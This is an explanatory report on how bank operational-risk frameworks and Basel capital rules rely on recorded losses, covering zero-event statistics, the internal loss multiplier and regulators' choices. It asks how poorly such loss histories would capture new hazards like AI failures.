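# How enterprise risk frameworks depend on loss histories and known hazards, and whether AI risk fits them

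## What an enterprise risk framework does and what it assumes

An enterprise risk framework is the set of lists, scores, limits, owners and reports that a whole organisation uses to manage its risks. Banks, insurers and electric utilities all use one, as do many other companies. *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a widely used general template for any type of risk in any industry. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and lays out a repeating process of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, then monitoring and reporting on them. The guideline is advisory, and ISO does not offer certification against it.

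Banks follow more specific guidance on operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from external events. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, introduced its principles in 2003 and revised them in 2011 and again in *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). The committee's current text is *Operational risk* (2026). Firms now want to apply the same kind of framework to hazards with little or no record, including AI. Whether that can work depends on what input each part of a framework needs, which is easiest to see by following one ordinary risk from start to finish.

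### One risk, from list to report

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, whether or not it ever has. For example, a trader at a bank could type the wrong figure into an order. Staff on the trading desk go through the steps of placing an order and note where a step could go wrong. They then enter "mistyped order" in the risk register, the file where the bank records each risk with its causes, controls and ratings.

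The entry needs a category from the bank's risk taxonomy, the fixed list into which it sorts its risks and losses. Gulija's *PRIMER* lists the Basel Committee's seven event types: fraud by insiders, fraud by outsiders, employment disputes and workplace accidents, improper dealings with clients or faulty products, damage to buildings and other property, system breakdowns, and mistakes in carrying out transactions. A mistyped order belongs to the last type, which the Committee calls "execution, delivery and process management". The category helps to settle who is responsible and which past losses count as comparable. The Committee warns that a bank with an inconsistent taxonomy is more likely to miss a risk or leave it without anyone in charge.

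Next the desk scores the risk for likelihood and impact, often on scales from one to five. It scores both the inherent risk, before any safeguards, and the residual risk, with the safeguards in place. It then compares the residual score with the bank's risk appetite, the amount and type of risk the board has decided in advance to accept. If the risk is too large, the bank has to strengthen its safeguards, buy insurance or give up the activity.

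The head of the desk becomes the risk's owner and is responsible for keeping it within the limit. The safeguards, called controls, might include a hard block on orders above a set size, an on-screen warning and a daily check of trades against accounts. The IIA (2020), the internal auditors' professional body, updated the older "three lines of defense" into the three lines model. In this model, the business unit manages its own risks as the first line, and specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge it as the second. Internal audit is the third line. It is independent of management, answers to the board and, according to the IIA, gives the board assurance on how well the organisation manages risk.

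Reports then go to senior management and the board. Under the Basel guidance, they should cover breaches of the risk appetite, recent significant losses and their root causes, relevant outside events, and emerging risks. Emerging risks are new or changing risks for which there is too little experience to estimate likelihood or cost.

On 2 May 2022 this risk materialised at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, a British arm of the American bank Citigroup. A trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but, through an input error, created a basket worth $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm designed to place the order in portions over the rest of the day, and $1.4 billion of shares were sold on European markets. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential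 Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the largest financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million, partly for breaching the PRA's rule that a firm must have effective risk management systems (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

Citi evidently knew of the hazard, since it had controls against it. Daily Sabah's *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures* (2024) reported that the PRA blamed missing hard blocks and poorly calibrated controls. ISO's definition of a control includes a note that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. A framework can therefore fail even on a hazard it is well suited to handle.

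### How firms count losses

When an incident costs a bank money, the bank records a loss event with an amount, a date and a category. These records make up its loss history, which analysts use to estimate how often losses occur (frequency) and how large each one is (severity).

Multiplying frequency by average severity gives the expected loss, the average cost per year. The unexpected loss is the amount by which losses in a chosen extreme year, such as the worst in a hundred, exceed the expected loss. A firm can cover its expected loss through prices and budgets, but it needs capital or insurance to cover the unexpected loss.

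Some invented figures show how the two can differ. Suppose a bank's traders make 200 small input errors a year at an average cost of $5,000, for a total of $1 million, and that once in twenty years, on average, an error costs $100 million. The large error averages $5 million a year, so the true expected loss is $6 million a year, and five-sixths of it comes from an event that most traders at the bank will never see. The worst year in a hundred costs about $101 million, so the unexpected loss is about $95 million.

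Losses like these have a heavy tail, meaning that a very few large events make up most of the total. Gulija describes operational losses in general as many small ones and a few extremely large ones, and says this makes them difficult to measure. At the invented bank, for example, there is a 60% chance that ten years of records contain no large error. Its analysts would then estimate the expected loss at $1 million. If the board had set a limit of $2 million a year, they would report the risk as comfortably inside the limit when it was really three times the limit, even though their arithmetic was correct and they had some 2,000 recorded losses to work from.

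### Two assumptions and three cases

An enterprise risk framework assumes that each hazard is already on a list, because otherwise nobody scores it, owns it or builds a control for it. It also assumes that past losses show how often the hazard occurs and how much damage it does.

The Basel guidance makes some provision for cases where these fail. It describes banks analysing each event for signs of new risks and calls on them to assess new products before launch. It also describes scenario analysis, in which experts meet to estimate how rare, severe events might unfold and what they would cost. The inputs to those meetings usually include internal and external loss data, so the estimates may still rely partly on past losses.

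The underlying distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not know this, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that it cannot be grouped with others. Grouping matters in practice because an insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but the yearly total across enough similar houses is fairly steady, so the insurer can charge for it. An insurer cannot price a one-off event this way.

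Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. In his view, even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them by almost any common feature. He also observed that a person facing a single decision tends to express an opinion as a probability, as so many successes in so many trials, and then to feel about it as they would about any other probability. Risk registers make the same habit easy, because a likelihood score of 2 looks the same in the report to the board whether it rests on thousands of recorded errors or on one manager's hunch.

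Knight's distinction separates the hazards on a firm's risk list into three cases. The mistyped order is a known hazard with data. The bank can name it and has many examples to count, though perhaps too few large ones. For a bank that has never lost its main data centre, that loss is a known hazard without data. The bank can describe the event, appoint an owner and build a backup site, but it cannot estimate frequency or severity from its own loss history. Other firms may have recorded such losses, which is why the Basel Committee encourages banks to gather other firms' loss data.

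The remaining case is a hazard nobody has listed. It has no entry to score, and no one is looking for it in the loss data. Knight allowed for something similar as an extreme case, in occurrences so "revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that he hardly counted them as errors of judgement. Better statistics do not help with an unlisted hazard until somebody has thought of it. They can help a little with a known hazard that has no data, and the limits of that help can be stated exactly.

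### What an empty record proves

A clean record is evidence of safety, but only up to a point. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons who report no deaths or complications in a series of keyhole operations that, after n patients without a given complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n.

The same rule holds for years. Suppose a hazard strikes at a steady average rate of λ events a year, each independent of the others. The chance of no event in n years is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which n years without an event would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/n. Ten years without an event are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.3 events a year, or roughly one every three years.

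A stricter standard of proof raises the upper bound on the event rate. When no events have been observed, *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives exact upper limits on the expected number of 3.00 with 5% in the upper tail, 3.69 with 2.5% and 6.91 with 0.1%. At the 0.1% level, a firm that has gone ten years without an event cannot rule out an average rate of one every seventeen months. Lowering the 95% bound to one event per century takes 300 years without an event.

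The bound is the highest rate that the record does not rule out, not a best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) when a single figure is needed. For ten years without an event, that gives 0.04 a year, or one event in 25 years. In one of their examples, a hospital changed its treatment of sepsis and then saw no preventable deaths among 50 patients, against a national risk of 1 in 100. The 3/n rule puts the hospital's risk at no more than 6%, which leaves open whether anything improved. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they read as a reduction. That reading is generous, because if the risk had stayed at exactly 1%, the hospital would still have had a 60% chance of seeing no such death in 50 patients.

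With so little data, the answer depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this with Bayesian methods, which combine a prior belief about a probability with the evidence. After ten trials without an event, the 95% upper limit ranged from almost zero to 24% across several standard priors that statisticians regard as neutral. In another example, a new contrast agent for X-rays had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for its risk, but a prior built on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% lowered the limit to 0.11%. Nearly all of that reduction came from knowledge of the old agent and the judgement that the new one was similar. An analyst has much less prior knowledge to use when a hazard doesn't closely resemble any known one.

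Using the upper bound can also understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the 3/n bound for the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the average of the full distribution gave 5.3%. The bound made the disorder look less likely because it set the false-alarm rate high. Quigley and colleagues add that when an analyst combines several such bounds, the result is more pessimistic than the 5% level of each one.

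The calculation also assumes that any event would have shown up in the data. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* has medical reviewers ask how thorough the search for harm was, and how many cases it covered and for how long. Both questions apply directly here. At a bank, much depends on what staff record. Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*. Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it an hour and a half after the payment went through. No money left the bank, so a database of losses alone would have no entry for the error. That is a good reason to record near misses as well, as the Basel guidance says banks typically do.

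Even a perfectly kept record with no losses in it doesn't show how large a loss could be. The 3/n bound limits only frequency, and when losses are heavy-tailed, severity matters most. Other firms' records can tighten the bound on frequency. A hundred banks that have each gone ten years without a loss provide a thousand bank-years of data, which lowers the bound to one event in about 330 bank-years. But this holds only if the banks are alike and their losses are independent. If a single event would hit all hundred banks at once, pooling their records adds nothing to the original ten years.

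## How banks turn recorded losses into capital requirements

Bank regulators use a bank's loss history to help set how much capital it must have against operational risk. Capital is mainly money from shareholders and retained earnings, rather than from depositors and lenders, and it can absorb losses. As the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, explains, this makes a bank less likely to fail and reduces the damage if it does.

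Regulators began to treat operational risk as a separate concern after a rogue trader brought down the British bank Barings in 1995. They introduced the first explicit capital requirement for it in 2004 with Basel II, a revision of the Committee's rules. Sands, Liao and Ma (2016) estimated in *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements* that the 30 banks most important to the global financial system held about $411 billion of equity against operational risk.

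### What a bank has to record

Suppose that in March 2022 a bank employee loads the wrong figures into a system that processes clients' trades. Staff discover the error in June 2024, after clients have lost money. That year the bank sets aside €3 million for their claims, and in 2025 it settles them for €3.5 million. Its insurer pays it €1 million in 2026.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the chapter of the Basel framework now in force, sets the rules for recording losses. A loss event counts if its net cost over a ten-year window reaches €20,000, although national supervisors may raise the threshold to €100,000 for all but the smallest banks. The threshold applies to the whole event, so an error that costs €16,000 one year and another €7,000 the next exceeds it.

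The bank records three dates for each event. Here the date of occurrence is March 2022 and the date of discovery is June 2024. The date of accounting is when the cost reaches the bank's profit and loss account, and there can be several. Only accounting dates matter for capital, so the bank enters nothing for 2022. It enters €3 million in 2024 and €0.5 million in 2025, then subtracts €1 million in 2026 once the insurer has paid. The delay is often longer than in this example. In Sands and colleagues' data on publicly reported losses, the median event had begun six years before its publication or settlement.

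Banks treat losses with a common root cause as a single event. If hackers steal customer data and criminals then defraud hundreds of customers, the bank records the refunds and the cost of replacing cards in one entry.

The bank also has to be able to assign each event to one of the Committee's seven event types:

| Event type | Examples in the Basel rules |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Theft by staff, unauthorised trades, bribes |
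| External fraud | Robbery, forgery, hacking damage |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Discrimination claims, compensation for injuries |
| Clients, products and business practices | Aggressive sales, market manipulation, money laundering, model errors |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Hardware and software failures, power cuts |
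| Execution, delivery and process management | Data-entry errors, missed deadlines, disputes with suppliers |

The wrongly loaded figures belong in the last type, with the mistyped order, but other events are harder to classify. Several banks manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, ask whether that was internal fraud or a bad business practice.

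Each loss stays in the capital calculation for ten years. A supervisor can allow a bank to remove a loss earlier if it is no longer relevant, for instance because the bank has sold the business where it happened, but the Committee expects this to be rare.

### Pooling losses through ORX

Banks pool their loss data through consortia. The largest, the Operational Riskdata eXchange (ORX), has run since 2002. Members report every loss above €20,000 and receive the combined database in return. Ames and colleagues reported that it held about 350,000 events from 65 firms in 20 countries in early 2015. By 2023, when ORX published *Basel III and standardised approaches to capital*, the database covered 21 years.

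Pooling gives banks more data on large losses, but with less detail. To protect its members, ORX removes the bank's name and any account of what happened. A bank looking at another bank's €2 billion loss can see the region, business line and event type, but little else, so it has trouble showing that the same loss could not happen to it. Ames and colleagues point out that the LIBOR fines could drive the capital estimates of banks that had no part in setting LIBOR.

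Public databases, which draw on press reports and company accounts, do describe how a loss happened. But they contain only losses that became public, and banks have little reason to publicise their own.

### The loss distribution approach

Basel II allowed banks to calculate their capital requirement in several ways. The simplest set it at 15% of average annual gross income. The most complex, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), used the bank's own statistical model. American regulators made the AMA compulsory for large banks.

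An AMA model had to use four kinds of information: the bank's own losses, other banks' losses, expert scenarios, and assessments of the bank's business environment and controls. The scenarios and assessments let the calculation include hazards with no recorded losses, but models in the United States relied mostly on recorded losses. Regulators there worried that banks would use expert judgement to justify holding less capital, and according to Ames and colleagues, the industry widely believed that these inputs could only increase capital requirements.

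Most AMA banks used the loss distribution approach. They began by sorting their losses into cells. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, describe the full Basel II grid of eight business lines by seven event types, which makes 56 cells, though banks often merged cells with little data. For each cell, analysts then did the following:

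1. They fitted a frequency distribution to the number of losses per year. The usual choice was the Poisson distribution, which needs only an average rate.
2. They fitted a severity distribution to the size of the losses. A common choice was the lognormal, which has two parameters: μ sets the typical size of a loss, and σ sets how heavy the tail is.
3. They combined the two by simulation. A computer draws a number of losses for one imaginary year, draws a size for each, adds them up, and repeats this perhaps a million times.

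The analysts then combined the cells, using an assumption about how strongly losses in different cells were correlated. If N is the number of losses in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on are their sizes, the annual total is Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N. The required capital, called the 99.9% one-year loss, is the amount K that Z has a 0.001 probability of exceeding. In a million simulated years, only 1,000 have totals above K. A bank could subtract its expected loss from K if it had already made provision for that loss.

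The method usually assumes that losses are independent of one another and that their number is unrelated to their size. Ames and colleagues doubt both assumptions. For example, a single business practice, careless mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis, led to many legal claims.

### Why ten years of losses are too few

Suppose one cell has an average of 25 losses a year. With heavy-tailed losses, a catastrophic year is nearly always a year with one enormous loss, not one with an unusual number of fairly large ones. The chance that the annual total exceeds some very high amount K is therefore close to the chance that a single loss does, which is about 25 times the probability that any given loss exceeds K. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives

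25 × P(X > K) = 0.001, so P(X > K) = 1/25,000.

The bank needs to estimate a loss so large that only one in 25,000 losses reaches it, but it has recorded only 250 losses in ten years. There is a 99% chance that none of them is that large. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) use the size of this one loss to approximate the capital requirement, with a small correction for the year's other losses.

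A cell with more losses has the same problem. At 2,500 losses a year, the bank has 25,000 losses after ten years but has to estimate the one-in-2.5-million loss. The shortfall is a factor of 100 at any loss rate, because the record covers ten years and the standard refers to a thousand. Pooling helps less than the size of the ORX database suggests. Even if all 65 members in 2015 had contributed since 2002, they would have supplied fewer than 850 bank-years of data, and several of the largest losses in that data hit many banks at once.

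The estimate therefore depends on which curve analysts choose and how they extend it beyond the data. Peters and colleagues showed how much this matters by simulating a large bank with about 1,000 losses a year, ten of which came from a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution. With σ at 2.5, the bank lost €769 million in an average year and its 99.9% loss was €14.6 billion. With σ at 2.8, the average rose to €1.1 billion, while the 99.9% loss nearly tripled to €42 billion.

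Ten years of data could not reliably distinguish between those two banks. Ten years would produce about 100 losses from the heavy-tailed distribution, and an estimate of σ from 100 losses has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.35. Even that margin assumes that the lognormal is the right curve and that the analyst knows which losses to fit it to.

The same thing happened with real data when Ames and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to one category of losses at an unnamed American AMA bank. A range of values for μ and σ fitted almost equally well, and the resulting capital could be $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. In the talk *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data*, Mignola (2010) had already called it "extremely challenging" to meet the 99.9% standard with the available data.

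### Why the Committee withdrew internal models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed removing the AMA. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cites the AMA's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices among banks. These had made capital figures more variable and harder to compare, and had eroded confidence in them. The Committee did not give the shortage of data as its main reason, but that shortage is related to the variability of the figures. When several curves fit the losses equally well but give answers that differ tenfold, two competent teams can easily reach very different figures for the same bank.

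Critics thought the proposed replacement was worse. Peters and colleagues wanted to keep internal models and standardise how banks built them. Mignola and colleagues, who worked at the banks Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, calculated that the new formula would require at most 50% more capital from the riskiest bank of a given size than from the safest. Internal models could make the difference more than thirtyfold, which is useful only if they measure each bank's risk accurately. In their simulations, a simple internal model also gave steadier results than the formula. But they drew the simulated losses from a lognormal distribution and then fitted a lognormal to them, so their test left out the choice of distribution, which is a large part of the difficulty with real losses.

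The Committee confirmed the change in December 2017, after revising the formula. The new approach took effect in the Basel framework in January 2023, though countries have followed their own timetables. The calculation no longer uses other banks' losses or expert scenarios.

### The present formula

The formula has two factors:

capital = BIC × ILM

A bank calculates its business indicator component (BIC) from its business indicator (BI), a measure of business volume that it takes from its financial statements and averages over three years. The BI adds up amounts for interest, leases and dividends, for fees and other services, and for gains or losses on financial assets. The BIC is 12% of the first €1 billion of the BI, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that.

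The internal loss multiplier (ILM) depends on the bank's loss history:

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. When LC equals BIC, the expression in brackets is e and the multiplier is exactly 1. The multiplier rises above 1 if LC is larger than BIC and falls below 1 if it is smaller. The logarithm and the power of 0.8 both dampen the effect of losses, so doubling a bank's losses never raises its capital requirement by more than about 26%. For banks with a BI of €1 billion or less, the multiplier is normally fixed at 1, and national supervisors may fix it at 1 for every bank in their country.

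A bank with a BI of €10 billion has a BIC of 12% of €1 billion plus 15% of €9 billion, or €1.47 billion. If its losses have averaged €50 million a year, its LC is €750 million and LC/BIC is 0.51. The multiplier is then about 0.83, and the required capital is about €1.23 billion.

The bank then has a single loss of €1 billion, while its other losses continue as before. Its ten-year average rises by €100 million to €150 million, and its required capital rises to about €1.67 billion. The table compares this with two other cases for the same bank.

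| Ten-year record | Average annual losses | LC | ILM | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | €0 | €0 | 0.54 | €0.80bn |
| Ordinary losses only | €50m | €0.75bn | 0.83 | €1.23bn |
| Losses that make LC equal BIC | €98m | €1.47bn | 1.00 | €1.47bn |
| Ordinary losses and one of €1bn | €150m | €2.25bn | 1.14 | €1.67bn |

These figures keep the BI fixed. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* also counts operational losses among the expenses that feed into the BI, so the €1 billion loss could raise the BIC by up to €50 million while the loss remains in the three-year average.

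The hazard that caused the loss did not raise the multiplier until the loss was recorded in the accounts. The hazard may have existed for years, and its annual probability could have been one in ten or one in a thousand without changing the multiplier. Unless the supervisor agrees to exclude the loss, it then adds about €450 million to the requirement for ten years, even if the bank fixes the cause within a month.

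The multiplier also does not depend on how the losses were distributed by size. Under the 2016 proposal, losses above €10 million and €100 million carried extra weight. In the final version, one loss of €1 billion has the same effect as 20,000 losses of €50,000, though the two records suggest very different worst-case years. The event type does not matter either. Under the AMA, a bank's capital could change enormously depending on which cell a large loss was put in, whereas the present formula uses only the total.

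### What the charge for size covers

A defender of the formula can reply that the BIC rises with the size of the bank, whatever hazards it faces. The bank in the example needs about €800 million of capital even with no recorded losses, and that capital is not reserved for particular causes. Before its €1 billion loss, the bank had to hold €1.23 billion against operational risk, which was enough to cover the loss even though it had never had one like it. The same capital would cover a loss from a failed AI system.

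This is an advantage over a charge that depended only on past losses. But the charge for size does not respond to new hazards. The BI leaves out spending on staff and information technology, so a bank that moved work from employees to an AI system without changing its income would have the same BIC. Sands and colleagues make the broader point that two banks could have the same requirement while facing very different levels of risk. When supervisors fix the multiplier at 1, the requirement depends only on size, and the Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, described the result as a tax that grows with the organisation.

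The charge for size may itself reflect past losses. For a 2014 forerunner of the formula, the Committee fitted severity distributions to loss data from many banks, estimated a 99.9% loss for each bank, and looked for the financial-statement items that best predicted that loss. Peters and colleagues criticise this procedure for assuming that all banks' losses come from a common distribution. The final rules use different percentages, but if these rest on similar evidence, they cover hazards that had already cost some bank money, and a hazard that had cost no bank money is covered only by whatever margin is left over.

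The capital may also be hard to use when a loss comes. Sands and colleagues object that under the 2016 proposal a large loss would reduce a bank's capital and raise its requirement at the same time. The final formula works the same way. If the bank in the example had exactly the required capital, the €1 billion loss and the resulting €450 million increase in its requirement would leave it about €1.45 billion short before tax. It might then have to cut lending, which the capital was meant to prevent. Sands and colleagues would prefer a buffer that a bank could use after a large loss and rebuild on a schedule agreed with its regulator. The size of the buffer would depend partly on the regulator's judgement of that bank's particular risks. They note that several regulators, including the PRA and the US Federal Reserve, had already begun to assess specific future losses in their stress tests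 or their reviews of individual banks.

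## How well past losses predict future ones, and how quickly the record ages

The internal loss multiplier is useful only if banks that lost more in the past go on to lose more in the future. Curti and Migueis, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, tested this with confidential data in *The information value of past losses in operational risk* (2023). They found that past losses help predict future ones, but that their predictive value fades within about three years and is weakest for losses that have little to do with how well a bank is run.

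### What 300,549 losses predict

The data came from 38 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They report their operational losses to the Federal Reserve for its stress tests, which project what a bank would lose in a severe recession. The records cover 2000 to 2017 and contain 300,549 losses of at least $20,000, totaling more than $230 billion. Improper dealings with clients and faulty products made up 78% of that amount, and mistakes in carrying out transactions another 13%.

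For each bank, the economists tried to predict the total loss in one quarter from the average over the four quarters before it. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(next quarter's loss) = a + b × ln(average past loss) + other factors + error.

The logarithms reduce the influence of a few enormous losses. They also mean that a bank with 1% higher past losses should have losses about b% higher next quarter. The other factors are the bank's total assets, mix of income, profitability, capital ratio and share price volatility, how long it has been under the stress-testing regime, and the state of the economy.

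| Predictors | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Size and the other factors | 68% |
| The same, plus average past losses | 74% |
| The same, plus past frequency and past severity separately | 78% |

Size and the other factors contributed most of the predictive power, but past losses clearly added some; b was 0.51. When frequency and severity entered separately, their coefficients were 0.85 and 0.39.

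The gap between the effects of frequency and severity is wider than those coefficients suggest. The economists measured severity in millions of dollars and added 1 before taking the logarithm. Since the average loss at a typical bank was about $0.2 million, even a large percentage change in severity changes the logarithm very little. For such a bank, the equation implies that doubling the number of losses raises the predicted total by more than three-quarters, while doubling their average size raises it by less than 10%.

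The Basel formula uses only total losses, but on this evidence a bank with many small losses is likely to lose more next quarter than a bank that lost the same amount in a single event.

The frequency of past losses predicted future losses in all seven event types. Total past losses predicted them in every type except damage to physical assets. For system failures, larger past losses were associated with smaller later ones. Curti and Migueis think this may be because banks invest in resilience after a serious disruption.

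To see how quickly the information fades, they put four separate years of past losses into one equation. The coefficients were 0.28 for the most recent year, 0.26 for the year before, 0.17 for the third and 0.02 for the fourth, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Information about frequency faded fastest, with the latest year's count holding nearly all of what was useful. For severity, the averages from two and three years back were more informative than the latest one, because a single year contains so few large losses that a change takes several years to show.

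Capital is meant to cover losses in extreme years, so Curti and Migueis also estimated the 95th percentile of losses. A bank with 1% higher past losses had a 95th percentile about 0.74% higher. They call this a one-in-20-year loss, but they use quarterly totals, so a bank would exceed it about once in five years. Their earlier paper, *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (2016), used annual totals for 31 banks, so its 95th percentile is a one-in-20-year loss. In that paper, each additional loss above $100,000 in a bank's average year was associated with a 95th percentile about $4.6 million higher. The old Basel standard used a one-in-1,000-year loss, which is much more extreme, and 38 banks over 18 years supply fewer than 700 bank-years of data.

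### What the losses stand in for

Curti and Migueis think past losses reveal the quality of a bank's controls, its risk culture and its appetite for risk, which are hard to measure directly. These change slowly, so a bank that made many mistakes last year will probably make many this year. Curti and Migueis do not claim that one loss causes the next.

Damage to physical assets offers a partial test of this explanation, because storms and floods do not depend on a bank's culture. Past losses predicted this type of loss least well. The full set of predictors explained only 20% of the variation in these losses, compared with 80% for fraud by outsiders.

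Direct measures of risk management support the explanation less well. A published index of its quality did not predict losses once the economists had accounted for the other factors. The number of unresolved problems that Federal Reserve examiners had found at a bank did improve predictions, but adding it to an equation that already included past frequency and severity raised the share of variation explained only from 79.6% to 79.8%. Curti and Migueis conclude that losses are the better indicator of weak controls. Losses may also partly reflect lasting differences in what the banks do, which the financial factors capture only roughly. Such differences cannot fully explain why past losses predict future ones, because frequency kept nearly all its predictive power when the economists allowed for fixed differences between banks.

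If the explanation is right, a bank's loss history is a poor guide to any hazard that depends on neither its controls nor its culture, such as a flaw in software that hundreds of banks buy from the same supplier. A bank with a good record is as likely to have bought the software as a bank with a bad one, though it may notice the failure sooner and lose less.

AI failures fall somewhere between mistyped orders and storms. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to approve payments. Whether staff check the model's decisions and can stop it quickly depends on the bank, and the bank's past losses may be some guide to that. How often the model goes wrong depends largely on its developer, and the bank's loss history contains no information about the developer.

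The study also shows only which banks tend to lose more from the hazards that were already causing losses between 2000 and 2017. It does not measure a bank's exposure to hazards that had not yet cost any of them money. Once a new hazard causes losses at some banks, their records help predict losses at others. A 1% rise in the frequency of losses across the rest of the industry was associated with a 0.59% rise in a bank's own losses the next quarter, even after the economists accounted for that bank's own history.

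The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026) argues that if losses matter because they reveal weak controls, supervisors should try to observe the controls directly, through test results, overdue repairs and unresolved audit findings. The board develops methods for measuring operational risk, so it has an interest in the answer, but it proposes a fair test. Supervisors would check whether a standard rating of a bank's controls predicts the next period's loss frequency after accounting for the bank's size and three years of losses. If it did, they would have a measure that could worsen before the bank lost any money. The weak results for the two direct measures that Curti and Migueis tried are a reason for caution.

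### Which regulators use loss history

Several regulators have chosen to ignore loss history by fixing the multiplier at 1. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP16/22* (2022), a consultation on the British rules, proposed this and gave three reasons.

One argument concerns the shape of the formula. Required capital rises more and more slowly as losses grow, and the regulator thought a bank with very large past losses needed a more flexible method. A different formula could address this objection, which is to this particular multiplier.

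Another argument is that data on large losses are scarce and the events vary so much that one is a poor guide to the next. The findings on severity partly support this, since the average size of past losses did little to help predict a typical quarter. But past losses predicted bad quarters as well as ordinary ones, so the argument is strongest for the most extreme events, for which there is too little data to test it.

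The regulator's remaining reason is that losses become less informative as a bank's business changes, yet the formula weights a loss from nine years ago the same as one from last year. The American evidence strongly supports this reason. If losses are informative for about three years, most of the ten-year window adds noise.

The Prudential Regulation Authority still uses loss history in Pillar 2A, a separate requirement it sets for each bank. Its supervisors consider past losses alongside the bank's own forecasts and scenario analysis, and they can decide that an old loss no longer matters, which the formula cannot do.

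According to ORX, these are the choices that regulators outside the United States have made:

| Jurisdiction | Loss history in the formula | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No | January 2023 |
| Canada | Yes | February 2023 |
| Singapore | Yes | July 2024 |
| European Union | No | January 2025 |
| Switzerland | Yes | January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No | January 2027 |
| India | Yes | Not confirmed |

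Holding the multiplier constant can raise the requirement as well as lower it. The bank in the earlier example would need €1.47 billion both before and after its €1 billion loss, which is more than the €1.23 billion it would otherwise need before the loss and less than the €1.67 billion it would need after.

In July 2023, American regulators proposed using loss history. Travis Hill, then vice-chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), said he suspected that the proposal "overstates our ability to understand and predict operational risk", as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?*. In September 2024, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision outlined a revision that would drop the adjustment for past losses.

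The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026 for the largest and most internationally active banks. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) explains that the requirement would rise with a bank's volume of business, with reductions for activities such as investment management, where regulators have observed lower operational risk. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), risk-weighted assets would be 12.5 times the business indicator component. The bank must hold capital equal to 8% of that figure. Since 8% of 12.5 is 1, the required capital would equal the component itself, as it would with the multiplier fixed at 1.

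The law firm Holland & Knight calls the change the first explicit operational risk requirement for these banks, while another firm, Moore & Van Allen, points out that they already calculate one. These descriptions seem to conflict because large American banks currently calculate their capital ratios in two ways, one standardised and one using their internal models, and only the second includes operational risk. *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), a memo by Federal Reserve staff, explains that the proposal would replace both with a single calculation that includes operational risk but does not rely on banks' own models for it.

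Loss history would still affect American banks through the stress tests, which help set an additional capital buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Model Documentation* describes a plan to start projecting operational losses mainly with a loss distribution model in 2026. According to the staff memo, the new operational risk requirement and lower projected losses in the stress tests should roughly offset each other.

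The agencies accepted comments until 18 June 2026. The Financial Services Forum (2026), which represents large banks, asked for a single 12% rate instead of rates that rise with size, arguing that the stress tests already cover some of the same risk. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed large parts of the plan. Hill, by now the FDIC's chair, remained sceptical that regulators could measure operational risk with a complex formula and asked for views on a simpler one, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. When the agencies published the proposal, Mayer Brown wrote in *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) that they would probably finalise it later in the year.

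### When the hazard itself changes

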